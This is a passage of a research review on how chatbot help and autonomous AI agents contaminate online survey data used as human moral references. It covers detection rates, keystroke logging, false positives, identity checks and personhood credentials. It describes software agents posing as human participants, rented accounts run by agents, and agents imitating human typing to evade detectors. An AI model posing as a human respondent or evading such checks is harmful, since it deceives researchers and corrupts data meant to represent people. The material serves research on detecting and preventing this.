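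ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The lead author coded 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the model's classification on 88 of them. Even if ChatGPT had helped with every overlapping submission, the rate would have been only 1.76%, so misclassification could not have hidden a large problem in these histories.

Although 68% of the workers received help at least once, only 13.5% received it on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of all affected submissions. Workers also tended to ask for help with particular questions. When a submission involved several exchanges, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time the worker spent on the study.

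Most worrying for moral research, 55% of the affected submissions included help with a subjective or personal response, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation, and 53% included help with a bounded response, meaning a choice, rating or exact answer. Some people ask for help even with a 1-to-7 rating, which takes little effort to give. Prolific's optional detector for chatbot-assisted answers screens only open-ended questions, so it would miss help with bounded responses.

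The rate for moral surveys could be higher than 1%, because Sehgal and colleagues do not report how many of the 712,930 submissions required subjective answers. The rate of help with such answers was 0.55% if all of them did, but about 2.7% if only a fifth did. Bounded responses also include facts and calculations, so fewer than 53% of the affected submissions involved help with a rating.

Researchers paid for 99.6% of the affected submissions and 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases, the worker's conversation with ChatGPT contained the study's instruction not to use AI, and all 60 workers were paid. A worker's payment record is therefore almost no help in detecting chatbot use, although platforms and researchers rely on it to decide whom to trust.

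### How far the 1% can be trusted

The study covers only ChatGPT, and 76.5% of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. If they used those other services on studies as often as they used ChatGPT, the total rate would be about 2%. To reach 10%, they would have to use them nine times as often as ChatGPT, even though they were recruited because they used ChatGPT weekly. Recruiting only weekly users probably makes the estimate too high for Prolific as a whole. In a follow-up survey of Prolific workers, 63% reported using ChatGPT that often. If the rest never used it on studies, and workers in both groups took the same number of studies on average, the rate across the platform would be about 0.6%.

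Selection bias is harder to assess. Of 2,884 people who qualified for the original study, 767 donated their histories, and 425 of those later shared their Prolific records. Donors who shared their records had used ChatGPT about as often as donors who did not, but no such comparison exists for the people who never donated a history. Someone who relied on a chatbot for paid work might well have refused to donate, or deleted the conversations first. A few missing people could matter, because 21 workers account for most of the cases. Judging from the published figures, those 21 made about 82,000 submissions and had ChatGPT's help with roughly 5.5% of them. Doubling their number would raise the overall rate to about 1.5%, so selection would have to be severe to hide a rate of 10%.

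The 1% result also comes from a single platform, Prolific, which is among the better ones. The data don't justify applying it to Mechanical Turk or to a survey that anyone with a link can open. Even on Prolific, a single study may attract much more chatbot use than the average. Sehgal and colleagues found more chatbot help on longer and better-paid tasks, and the summarising experiments of 2023 show that the rate can be high when a task suits a chatbot.

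### Removing repeat users

Excluding the 21 heaviest users lowers the rate from 1.00% to 0.40%. A researcher running a single study cannot exclude them this way, because the calculation ranks workers by conversations that only the workers and OpenAI can see. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms identify such workers by combining warning signs from many studies, and note that this kind of vetting improved data quality on Mechanical Turk in earlier research.

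Even a platform that knew exactly who its heaviest ChatGPT users were would discard mostly good data by removing them. In an average study of 1,000 people, they would contribute about 115 submissions, of which about six would have been written with a language model's help. About four such submissions would remain among the other 885. A panel with more than 200,000 members could easily spare the heaviest users, but removing them could bias a sample meant to represent human values. Help was about twice as likely for each standard-deviation increase in a worker's daily ChatGPT use, so the platform would mainly be removing enthusiastic users, whose views about technology, and perhaps about other things, may differ from everyone else's.

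### Whether contamination is rising

Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable increase in contamination over more than three years, although chatbots improved greatly in that time. If ChatGPT users delegated more of their survey work because the models had improved, the effect was too small to detect. This counts against the claim that online judgments are increasingly unusable, which assumes that contamination is growing.

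However, their design would miss growth from new users. They counted a worker's submissions only from that worker's first visible ChatGPT message, so the flat trend describes behavior after people start using ChatGPT. Almost nobody had started in December 2022, and most Prolific workers now use it weekly, so the rate across the whole platform has probably risen from near zero. If habits stay the same, the rate will level off at about 1%, even when every worker uses ChatGPT weekly.

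A classifier estimated that about a third of summaries written on Prolific in 2023 were machine-written, while Xu and Malkin flagged 8% in 2025. This comparison does not settle whether vetted panels remain usable, because people are more likely to seek help with summarising a medical abstract than with giving an opinion about drones. Xu and Malkin also flagged nobody among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use AI. That is encouraging, but a sample of this size could produce the same result by chance even if the true rate were nearly 6%.

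The evidence on agents is thinner and has changed more. In *The Bots Have Arrived*, an undated CloudResearch post, Robinson reports that the company has now found fully autonomous agents on its platforms, having previously detected none. They make up less than 0.1% of traffic, and most are easy to catch. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that 10.8% of respondents on one of those platforms failed their AI tests. Both figures could be right if most of the respondents who failed were people using chatbots or not paying attention. But CloudResearch can count only the agents it recognises, so its figure could be too low.

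In *Searching for survey bots*, Gasior (2026) reached a similarly low figure for another company's panel suppliers. He tested 200 American respondents who had passed the standard quality checks, using visual puzzles that people usually solve and language models usually fail. He estimated that at most 2% to 3% were bots, and thought most of the failures more likely came from inattentive people.

One earlier warning about Prolific has lost its support. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accept that unusual response times did not establish that bots were present in their data. But they present videos in which bots created by prompting alone complete three typical behavioural experiments. This weakens the argument that nobody would bother to develop a bot for the small rewards participants receive.

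In May 2026, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), called the threat on the main platforms "more hypothetical than empirical" in *The AI agent debate in online research*. This fairly describes the data up to then, but the ChatGPT records end in February 2026 and cannot show the effect of agents released since. Gordon himself told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

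### What 1% does to a moral reference

The table applies the mixture formula to the invented item from earlier, where the gap is 1 point, and to releasing rightfully convicted prisoners, which people rated −1.35 and where GPT-4o-mini's gap is unusually large. The last row counts every failed test on Prolific as a model's answer, which is almost certainly too pessimistic.

| Contamination rate | Shift on the invented item | Respondents needed before the shift equals the standard error | Observed mean on the prisoners item |
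|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40% (heaviest users removed) | 0.004 | 250,000 | −1.33 |
| 1.00% (all observed workers) | 0.010 | 40,000 | −1.30 |
| 1.32% (top of the confidence interval) | 0.013 | 23,000 | −1.28 |
| 6.0% (all failed tests on Prolific) | 0.060 | 1,100 | −1.04 |

At 1%, contamination is too small to matter for most comparisons between a model and the average person. Removing the heaviest users lowers a rate that was already low enough. Measuring a gap of 0.99 points when the true gap is 1.00 would not change anyone's conclusion about a model, and few moral surveys approach 40,000 respondents per item.

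Careless respondents probably do more damage than AI-generated answers. Justin Sulik, a co-author of the platform comparison, told the Association for Psychological Science that 5% to 10% of online data are likely to be junk, depending on the platform. If 10% of respondents clicked at random on the prisoners item, its average would move from −1.35 to about −1.22, a larger shift than 1% contamination would cause. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in human data quality between platforms had several times the effect of agents or chatbot help. Bradley puts the cost of one good respondent at $8.26 on panels that recruit their own members and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other companies' participants. Prolific recruits its own members, but the comparison is a reason not to choose a source by its advertised price.

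Even 1% contamination can mislead a researcher who studies rare opinions or close divisions like the one in the earlier trolley example. If 0.5% of people find a cruel act acceptable and every contaminating answer endorses it, the view will look three times as common as it is.

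## The case for recording how answers are typed

Researchers who need cleaner data than a vetted panel supplies, or who recruit from a less reliable source, can look for assisted responses by recording how participants enter their answers. A chatbot's paragraph may read exactly like a person's, but participants usually paste it into the answer box all at once. These records, which survey researchers call paradata, provide good evidence about written answers but much weaker evidence about moral ratings, which take only one click.

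### From keystrokes to a flag

A web browser registers each action on a page as an event, and a short script in the survey can store these events with their times. Xu and Malkin stored key presses, mouse activity, copies and pastes along with their text, and each time a participant left the survey's tab.

The researcher decides whom to flag by comparing this log with the submitted answer. Someone who types a 240-character reply presses about 240 keys, and more if they correct themselves. If the log shows one paste and 15 key presses, the participant did not type that reply on the page. A person then needs to check the log, because dictation, spelling correction and phone keyboards that complete words all add characters without key presses.

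*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher et al., 2026) reports three Prolific studies that used this procedure with 928 participants between May and July 2025. The researchers' tool flagged people who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers then judged whether each of them could have typed it. They concluded that about 9% of participants had outsourced their answers, despite measures to deter this. Their preprint said that these people "submitted AI-assisted responses", but in the published article they more cautiously called the responses "consistent with AI assistance or other forms of outsourced responding". A log can show that text came from somewhere else, but usually not that a language model wrote it.

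The 9% is compatible with the 1% that Sehgal and colleagues found in ChatGPT histories from the same platform. Their figure covers submissions to all kinds of studies, including many that require no writing. The 9% covers participants in studies with written answers, and the keystroke tool also detects text from sources other than ChatGPT.

The people Asher and colleagues identified outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Under the mixture formula, if such people made up 9% of a group, they would raise its average by about 0.14 standard deviations, more than twice the standard error in a study of 300 people. In simulations, cheating at this level shrank experimental effects by 10%, as in the earlier example of a fall from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and raised the number of participants needed by up to 30%. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of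 the effect, a 10% smaller effect alone calls for 23% more participants (1/0.9² = 1.23). The rest of the increase presumably comes from the wider spread of scores when a few people do far better than everyone else.

### Pasting as a signal, and what happens when researchers block it

Xu and Malkin used patterns of copying and pasting to flag participants in their survey of 250 people. A single copy or paste was too common to mean much, since 31% of responses included one. They flagged participants who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, as well as those who had pasted at least once for every open-ended question. One participant pasted an answer that included "Ask ChatGPT", the text of a button in ChatGPT's interface, and deleted those words before submitting.

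The rates given earlier, 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, come from these rules together with admissions of AI use. The Prolific rate is four people out of 50. Across all three Prolific groups, including one that took a longer survey and one that promised not to use AI, the researchers flagged five people out of 150. None of the 150 admitted using AI, so a researcher who only asked would have flagged nobody.

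Other signals were less useful. Suspected chatbot users tended to take longer over the survey, with a median of about 607 seconds compared with 372, but the difference was not statistically significant. Frequent tab switching agreed with the paste-based classification for 79.9% of participants. This is only about three percentage points more than a rule that flagged nobody would have achieved, because 153 of the 199 participants in this analysis (77%) were not suspects.

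Xu and Malkin also disabled copying and pasting for 51 workers on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5% of this group may still have used a language model. That is far below 83.7%, but the figures are not directly comparable because the main detection method no longer worked. The answers did not reliably improve. In 29.4% of responses, workers answered an open question with "yes" or "no" or wrote something unrelated, such as "traffic jam" in response to a question about data policy. Another 13.7% of responses had no keystroke data, which suggests that those workers had interfered with the script.

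The researchers therefore advise leaving copy and paste enabled and recording its use. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* recommends disabling copy and paste, based on the summarising experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues. The advice may differ because the workers on the two platforms differ. If pasting is blocked, a Prolific worker may write an honest sentence, but a Mechanical Turk worker who would not have written one anyway may just type "yes". Researchers can also block pasting and still record the attempts, as Rilla and colleagues did.

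### How many flags are correct

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if assistance is rare. Suppose that a detector flags 95% of assisted answers (its sensitivity) and 2% of unaided ones (its false-positive rate). These figures are invented. For 10,000 answers, the results would be:

| Share of answers assisted | Assisted answers flagged | Unaided answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Contamination left after removing flagged answers |
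|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 32% | 0.05% |
| 9% | 855 of 900 | 182 of 9,100 | 82% | 0.5% |

The detector is equally good in both rows. When 1% of answers are assisted, there are 99 unaided answers for every assisted one, so wrongly flagging a small share of the unaided answers produces twice as many flags as the assisted answers do.

The same arithmetic applies to published accuracy figures. Gordon reports that Prolific's check for chatbot-assisted text had a false-positive rate of 0.6% in testing and that 98.7% of its flags were correct. Both figures can be true only if at least about three in ten of the test answers were assisted. In a study where 1% of answers are assisted, at most about 63% of the flags would be correct, even if the check caught every case.

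This matters more when researchers use flags to refuse payment than when they use them to drop answers from the analysis. At either rate in the table, dropping flagged answers removes nearly all of the contamination and only about 2% of the unaided answers. But at the 1% rate, two-thirds of the people refused payment would have done nothing wrong. Prolific tells researchers that its techniques can inform exclusions from the analysis but are not in themselves grounds for rejecting a participant.

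Dropping answers can still bias a human reference if the wrongly flagged people hold different views. If their average rating differs by one point from that of the other unaided participants, removing 2% of people shifts the human mean by 0.02 points. That is twice the shift that 1% contamination causes when the model's average rating differs from the human average by one point. On a vetted panel with little contamination, a careless filter could therefore do more harm than the answers it is meant to remove.

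### The problem of the single click

Most human reference data on moral judgment consists of ratings or choices. People ask chatbots for help with these, but giving a rating or choice involves almost no typing to inspect.

A rating page can still record some evidence of chatbot use. A participant who pastes a dilemma into a chatbot on the same computer has to copy it first, and the script can record that. Copying suggests chatbot use but is far from conclusive, because people also copy text to translate it or look up a word. Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier labelled 9% of summaries as machine-written when Prolific workers had not copied text, compared with the 55% mentioned earlier when they had.

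Mouse movements can help identify software agents. In Gordon's test, mouse tracking caught 94% of agent runs and passed 96% of people, but the thresholds probably need to be reset for each survey. At these rates, if 1% of respondents were agents, only about a fifth of those flagged would be agents. Like Prolific's bot check, mouse tracking would probably miss a person who clicks the answer a chatbot suggests.

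Researchers can ask for a short typed reason after the rating to get some text they can check. Fränken and colleagues collected 16 ratings from each participant. If a one-sentence reason takes half a minute, asking for one every time adds eight minutes, or $2 per person at the $15 an hour that Xu and Malkin paid. Asking after one randomly chosen item would cost about 13 cents per person.

The larger drawback is that asking for a written reason may change the data. People want help with writing more than with any other part of a survey, so a participant who would have chosen a rating unaided may open a chatbot to write the reason and ask it for the rating too. Having to justify a rating may also make participants deliberate more, or push them towards answers that are easier to defend. The results would then be harder to compare with older reference data collected without reasons. Researchers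 can limit these effects by asking for the reason only after the final rating and preventing participants from going back. Telling participants about the request in advance would undo much of the benefit. Asking a random half of the sample for reasons would show whether the request affects the ratings.

A pasted reason does not prove that the rating was assisted. The participant may have chosen a 3 unaided and then asked a chatbot to put their reason into better English. Pasting may instead be a sign of carelessness. Asher and colleagues found that the people they identified answered questionnaire scales less consistently, whereas a competent language model would be expected to answer consistently. In the drone survey, 67.4% of suspected chatbot users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others, although all three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered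 it correctly. They suggest that some people use a chatbot for the writing and click through the rest without paying attention.

The suspected users in the drone survey also gave different opinions on six of nine multiple-choice questions. They were more comfortable, for example, with a drone filming them in their bedroom. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so this is nearly a comparison between platforms. The lower consistency that Asher and colleagues found is better evidence, because all their participants came from Prolific. If careless clicking is the explanation, these ratings would move the average towards the middle of the scale, whatever the chatbot itself would answer. Removing them would still improve the reference, but using the model's answers to correct the average would address the wrong error.

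### Copying from a second device

A participant can photograph the question with a phone, read a chatbot's reply there and type it into the survey. The number of keystrokes then matches the length of the text, and the log shows no paste and no change of tab. A locked-down browser, which blocks other programs on the computer, would not prevent this.

Typing rhythm may still give some indication of whether a person is composing or copying. People composing an answer pause more before words and sentences, delete more, and go back to insert text, while those copying tend to type straight through. *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu et al., 2025) describes using keystroke and mouse data to detect such copying in the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam. The system passes its signals to human proctors. An exam essay provides many sentences to analyse, but a one-line reason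 for a rating may contain hardly any pauses or revisions.

Xu and Malkin doubt that many participants would retype a chatbot's answer, because retyping saves no time over writing their own. That is plausible for a paragraph, but copying a moral rating only requires typing a number. Software agents can also imitate human typing, so a natural-looking log does not prove that a person produced the answer.

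### Privacy and people who do not type

A full keystroke log contains more than the participant chose to submit. If someone types a frank opinion about abortion and then deletes it, the researcher can still read it. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises that logs should never capture sensitive information, only the pattern of input, such as whether a participant typed or pasted. This protects participants but loses some evidence, because a log without content would not have revealed the words "Ask ChatGPT". Prolific's checks run automatically, and the company says it can see only the result, not the submission.

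Xu and Malkin's consent form told participants that the researchers would record what they typed and where they clicked. Consent requires such disclosure, but it may also change behaviour. Some people may decide not to use a chatbot, which would make the measured rate of chatbot use lower than in an unmonitored survey. Others may become less willing to express an unpopular moral view, which would make the reference less accurate, and a keystroke log could not detect this.

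The method is hardest on people who enter text in unusual ways. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence with hardly any key presses, so someone who dictates because of a disability may look like someone who pasted from a chatbot. Prolific warns that home-made checks on typing speed and changes of window wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. It also tells researchers not to use its separate bot check in studies that require accessibility tools. Excluding disabled people would be unfair to them and distort a reference on questions where their experience affects their judgment, such as how to allocate medical care. Researchers can reduce the harm by asking participants how they entered their text and reviewing each flag before acting on it.

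A mistaken flag can also cost a worker income. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* tells participants that flags are sometimes wrong and are a signal for the researcher to review, not a decision. Workers can appeal a rejected submission to the researcher. But Prolific may temporarily stop a worker from taking studies, and its support team cannot shorten the restriction.

### What researchers do now

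Researchers currently rely mostly on warnings and judging the text by eye. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mainly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 had seen language models used in their data. This counts researchers rather than answers, and people worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

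Of the 44, 41 had expected the problem before collecting their data and 31 of those had taken precautions:

| Precaution | Researchers, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Warning participants about AI use | 21 |
| Attention checks | 19 |
| Disabling copy and paste | 10 |
| CAPTCHA puzzles, which ask users to show that they are human | 6 |

The evidence for the two most common precautions is weak. Asking people not to use language models made little difference on its own in the summarising experiments, and the models easily pass ordinary attention checks. Of the ten researchers who had expected the problem but taken no precautions, five did not know what to do.

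To recognise assisted answers, 28 of the 44 researchers looked for a writing style that seemed typical of AI, and 28 looked for unusually fast completion. Speed can reveal careless work, but the suspected chatbot users in the drone survey were, if anything, slower than the rest. When researchers found suspect answers, 25 excluded them and 6 kept them without special treatment. Seventeen rejected the workers' submissions, even though their evidence was often subjective. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their exclusion rules and compare the results with and without the excluded answers.

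## The case for verified identity and proof of personhood

A panel can also check people before they answer anything. Keystroke logs and AI tests examine each response, and they fail when a contaminated response looks normal. An identity check examines the person who holds the account, so it works the same way for an essay and for a single click. But a researcher needs three things to be true: a real person holds the account, that person has no other account, and that person produced the answer. The usual tools support these claims unevenly:

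| Tool | A real person holds the account | They have only one account | They produced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document and face check at sign-up | Yes, unless someone fakes the check or sells the account | If the panel compares applicants with existing members | No |
| Repeated face checks | Yes, and the same person can still pass as its owner | If the panel compares faces across accounts | No |
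| Phone number and public records | In part: people can use someone else's details | In part: one person can have several numbers | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes, unless the holder lends or sells it | Yes, for each organisation that issues credentials | No |

None of these tools can show who produced an answer. Westwood points out that identity validation can confirm that a human starts a survey, but not that a human completes it.

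### Identity-verified pools

Applicants to an identity-verified pool typically photograph an official document and their own face, and software compares the two. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, warn that AI tools can fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence and fraudsters can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. Some checks ask applicants to move their head on live video, but AI-generated faces can increasingly do this too. In the United States, a service that checks licence data against official records may catch some forgeries, but it does not compare the applicant's face with the photograph on file.

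A single identity check shows who opened an account but not who uses it a year later. Westwood therefore wants panels to disclose how often they verify members again, how many surveys each member has recently completed, and whether members start surveys from the place where they registered.

Prolific advertises "bank-grade ID verification" and, for studies published since 31 March 2026, a "100% Human Guarantee". In its slogan, the company promises researchers "twice your money back for any AI agent our powerful study checks miss". Under the terms, however, it pays only when its own bot check rates a submission as "low authenticity", so a researcher gets nothing for an agent that evades that check. A "mixed" rating does not count, nor does the researcher's own evidence of AI use or a flag from Prolific's separate check for pasted chatbot text. The company pays in credits for further studies,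 not cash.

The guarantee gives Prolific a financial reason to keep out agents it can recognise, but it is not evidence that identity checks keep out the rest. Unless the flag is a false alarm, each payout means the identity check failed, because the account had already passed it. If Prolific published the numbers of payouts and eligible submissions, researchers could estimate how often verified accounts run agents that the company can detect.

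Other panels rely on phone numbers and public records. According to Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), the company requires members to have an American mobile number from a paid carrier and compares their details with sources such as the voter file. It also limits how many surveys members can take, which it argues leaves "no upside" to using a sophisticated agent. Like Gordon's argument about scale, this argument applies more to outsiders than to genuine members. Verasight gives no test results for these measures.

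### Bought and rented accounts

An account can also change hands after a real person has opened it. The Association for Psychological Science describes studies from 2018 to 2023 in which Litman and his team investigated Mechanical Turk workers with a record of poor data. They showed the workers pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant, which Indians call brinjal. Of the workers with poor records, 96% gave the Indian names. The team also held video interviews with respondents whose survey answers looked as if a bot had written them, and real people appeared. They lived abroad, often spoke little English, and took surveys for the money. The team also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs.

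Litman's company sells fraud screening, but the video interviews are hard to explain any other way. They show that a reference can be wrong even when every answer comes from a human. If a buyer in India uses an American's account, the researcher will record an Indian person's moral judgments as American ones.

A face check before each survey would stop a buyer who cannot reach the account's original owner, but not someone who rents the account from an owner who remains available to pass the checks. Renting could be profitable. On Westwood's figures for costs and payments, an account that uses an agent to complete ten surveys a week would leave $14.50 for the operator and the owner to share. The workers Litman's team interviewed answered the surveys themselves, but Westwood warns that people who sell accounts overseas could now use sophisticated AI tools.

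### How a personhood credential works

Document checks can leave a panel, or the company that does its checking, holding members' names and faces. A personhood credential is meant to prove that a member is a real person with only one account, without creating such a file. Designs vary, but a typical one works like this:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government, with evidence that depends on something done offline, such as obtaining a passport or appearing in person. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential.
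2. The issuer signs a credential, which the person keeps on their phone. The credential is tied to a secret number, *s*, that never leaves the phone.
3. When the person joins a panel, the phone combines *s* with the panel's identifier, *p*, using a function H that nobody can feasibly reverse. The result, H(*s*, *p*), is the person's pseudonym on that panel.
4. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. Here it shows that the pseudonym comes from a validly signed credential.
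5. The panel looks up the pseudonym. The same credential always produces the same pseudonym on the same panel, so the panel can recognise someone who applies twice or returns after a ban.

Adler and colleagues add that credentials should expire or require regular re-authentication, to limit theft and resale. They also require that nobody can link a person's activity on different services, even if the services and the issuer share their records. The pseudonyms meet this requirement because a different *p* produces an unrelated result.

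This privacy prevents researchers who recruit from several panels from seeing when the same person has answered on more than one. If they asked for a pseudonym based on the study's identifier instead of the panel's, they could recognise duplicates across panels without connecting a participant's moral judgments to their panel profile.

Some AI companies have commissioned work on collecting public views about how their systems should behave. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials could stop one person from contributing many times under different names.

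### What one account per person achieves

Suppose a panel has 1,000 accounts. One operator runs agents on 100 of them, and 50 of the other 900 members are real people who submit a chatbot's answers. Language models then supply 15% of the answers. If a credential limits the operator to one account, 51 of the remaining 901 accounts, or 5.7%, supply a model's answers. On the invented moral item from earlier, where the model's average is one point above people's, the error in the mean falls from 0.15 to 0.057 points. Almost all the remaining error comes from the 50 people who submit a chatbot's answers, whom the credential does not affect.

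The benefit depends on who supplies the model's answers:

| Source of the model's answers | Contamination before | Contamination after |
|---|---|---|
| One operator with 100 accounts, and 50 members who consult a chatbot | 15.0% | 5.7% |
| One operator with 100 accounts, and 9 members who consult a chatbot | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 100 members who each run an agent on their own account, and 50 who consult a chatbot | 15.0% | 15.0% |

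Sehgal and colleagues observed a 1% rate, or nine members out of 900, in ChatGPT histories from Prolific. These were real workers asking for help, and Prolific already limits people to one account, so a credential would probably add little there. It would help more in surveys that anyone with a link can open. Requiring a separate credential for each response might have prevented most of the surge in the podiatry survey.

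The operator could keep more than one account if the panel accepts several issuers, which Adler and colleagues recommend so that no single organisation controls access. With five issuers, the operator in the first example could keep five accounts, and contamination would be 6.1% instead of 5.7%. Renting other people's credentials is a bigger problem, because an operator who kept 30 accounts this way would leave contamination at 8.6%. Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms", in which people pass the check and then hand the account to an AI system. They claim only that credentials limit the scale of deception. To catch members who hand over their accounts after signing up, a service would still need other evidence, such as activity at all hours.

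### World ID and the European wallet

The largest personhood system is World ID, which uses a device called an Orb to scan users' irises and check that they have not enrolled before. It had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, according to Adler and colleagues, and about 18 million people with verified irises in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. World also offers two weaker levels of assurance, based on an official document or a selfie. In October 2026 it opened its identity app for downloads in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that World's "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb.

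That requirement makes World ID impractical for most surveys. Eighteen million people are about 0.2% of the world's population, so a random sample of 1,000 people would include about two of them. The partners World announced in April include Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder and Shopify, but no survey panel. According to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*, the company faces bans or regulatory enforcement in countries including Spain, Germany, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea. A study comparing moral judgments across countries could not assume that participants in every country could enrol.

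Matt Moynahan, who runs GetReal Security, objects that World verifies people at a single point in time and built its network by offering them cryptocurrency. Someone who enrolled for payment may be willing to rent out the credential. World replies that its new protocol lets a service confirm that the same verified person is present throughout an interaction. MPost's *Introducing The New World ID* calls this "human continuity". A panel could use the protocol to repeat the check during a survey, which would make renting an account harder.

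World is also developing tools that let an AI agent prove it acts for a real person. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, describes the company offering agent verification to banks alongside its checks on people. This may help a bank decide whether to accept a payment from an agent, but it could mislead a survey panel, because an agent could prove that a verified human had authorised it even if that human answered none of the questions. Panels would have to require proof directly from the participant and reject any that an agent presents for them.

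The European Union's Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for official credentials, could reach many more people. A regulation adopted in 2024 requires member states to offer one by the end of 2026. Adler and colleagues list the wallet among projects that aim to reveal as little as possible about the user. But proving one's age or nationality does not prove that one has only one account. To serve as a personhood credential, a wallet would also have to give each panel a stable pseudonym for the user and prevent the government from tracing its use. Adler and colleagues note that even a digital ID's validity period can make it easier to link a person's activities.

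Companies with an interest in the outcome are promoting much of this work. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the company that developed World ID. *Personhood credentials* has three corresponding authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI. The paper does not endorse World ID, and its contributors disagree about whether credentials should be based on government documents, social connections or biometrics.

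### What happened when Pew asked for names

Pew Research Center tested a simpler identity check and found that it made the data slightly worse. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) reports a November 2024 survey of 11,114 American adults from an online marketplace where people sign themselves up for surveys. Pew asked for their names and home addresses and looked for them in a commercial voter file, which lists nearly all registered voters. Campaign pollsters value such matches because an anonymous respondent can invent an age or a background. One pollster quoted in Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* argues that he could not know whether his sample was representative without them.

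Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their details, and Pew matched 73% of those. That left 36% of the sample, so a researcher who wanted 1,000 matched respondents would have to recruit about 2,800.

Pew compared matching with two other screening methods. One used trap questions, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station, which 10% claimed to have done. The other was an automated screening system from CloudResearch.

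| Sign of poor data | No screening | Trap questions | Automated screening | Voter-file match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average advantage of an answer listed first, in percentage points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Irrelevant, nonsensical or probably AI-written text answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |

The people who refused to give their details were better respondents than those who agreed. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. The rate was also 12% among those Pew matched to the voter file, so matching did not improve the data on this measure. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, and those details may have belonged to someone else.

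The same problem affected a question with a clear moral element. The answer that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay in the country legally was chosen by 43% of respondents when it came first and 34% when it came second. If some people always pick the first answer and the order does not affect anyone else, the difference of 9 percentage points is their share of the sample. That share was 14% among matched respondents and only 2% among those who had refused to give their details.

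These results do not show that every identity check would backfire. Pew recruited from an open marketplace and was mainly trying to remove people who answered carelessly or dishonestly. It classified only 1% of the text answers as probably AI-written, although it may have missed subtler ones. People who refuse to give their address for a single survey might accept an identity check if it let them join a panel that would pay them for years, or if they could use a credential that conceals their name. But a panel that verifies everyone at sign-up has no answers from the people who refused, so its researchers cannot measure how losing those people affects the results.

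### Exclusion and candour

Verification can bias a human reference the same way a careless filter does, but it may exclude far more people. If it excludes 64%, as in Pew's test, and the average ratings of those who remain and those who are missing differ by 0.02 points, the resulting error is about 0.013 points. That is larger than the error that 1% contamination adds to the invented moral item. Weighting by age and education can remove part of this error, but probably not the part due to differences related to privacy or trust in institutions.

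The exclusions are unlikely to be random. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identification, and warn that refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. Voter files omit many people who have not registered to vote. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, which would make the country's moral views look more uniform in the data than they are.

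People with disabilities may also find it harder to prove who they are. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) describes a survey of people who use devices to speak. After removing suspicious responses, the researchers asked the remaining 82 respondents for evidence, such as a photograph of their device or proof of membership in a relevant organisation, and validated 53. Some of the other 29 may have been impostors, but the researchers acknowledge that they may also have excluded genuine users who could not or would not provide proof.

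People who pass the check may become less candid. Westwood raises privacy concerns about identity validation, especially for surveys on sensitive topics. Adler and colleagues warn that people may fear exposure even when a credential reveals nothing about them, so promising them a pseudonym may not be enough to keep them candid. A panel that pays its members may also know their names from the payments.

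If identified participants hide views that others condemn, verification would distort reference data on moral views in the same direction as a model that avoids socially undesirable answers. Suppose 5% of people consider a cruel act acceptable, and one in five of them denies it once identified. The measured share would then be 4%. If instead a model that never approves of the act supplied 1% of the answers, the share would fall only to 4.95%.

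Researchers could measure this effect among panel members who have all passed the same identity check. They would randomly assign half to answer through their usual account and half through a pseudonym that the panel cannot trace, and tell members which they are using. A difference between the groups' ratings would reflect the effect of being identifiable, not differences between people who accept verification and those who refuse it.

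## The case for in-person and proctored collection

Supervising participants while they answer can show whether the answers are their own, which an identity check completed before the first question cannot. But supervision is expensive, the presence of another person can change what people say about moral questions, and interviewers can invent data.

### Degrees of supervision

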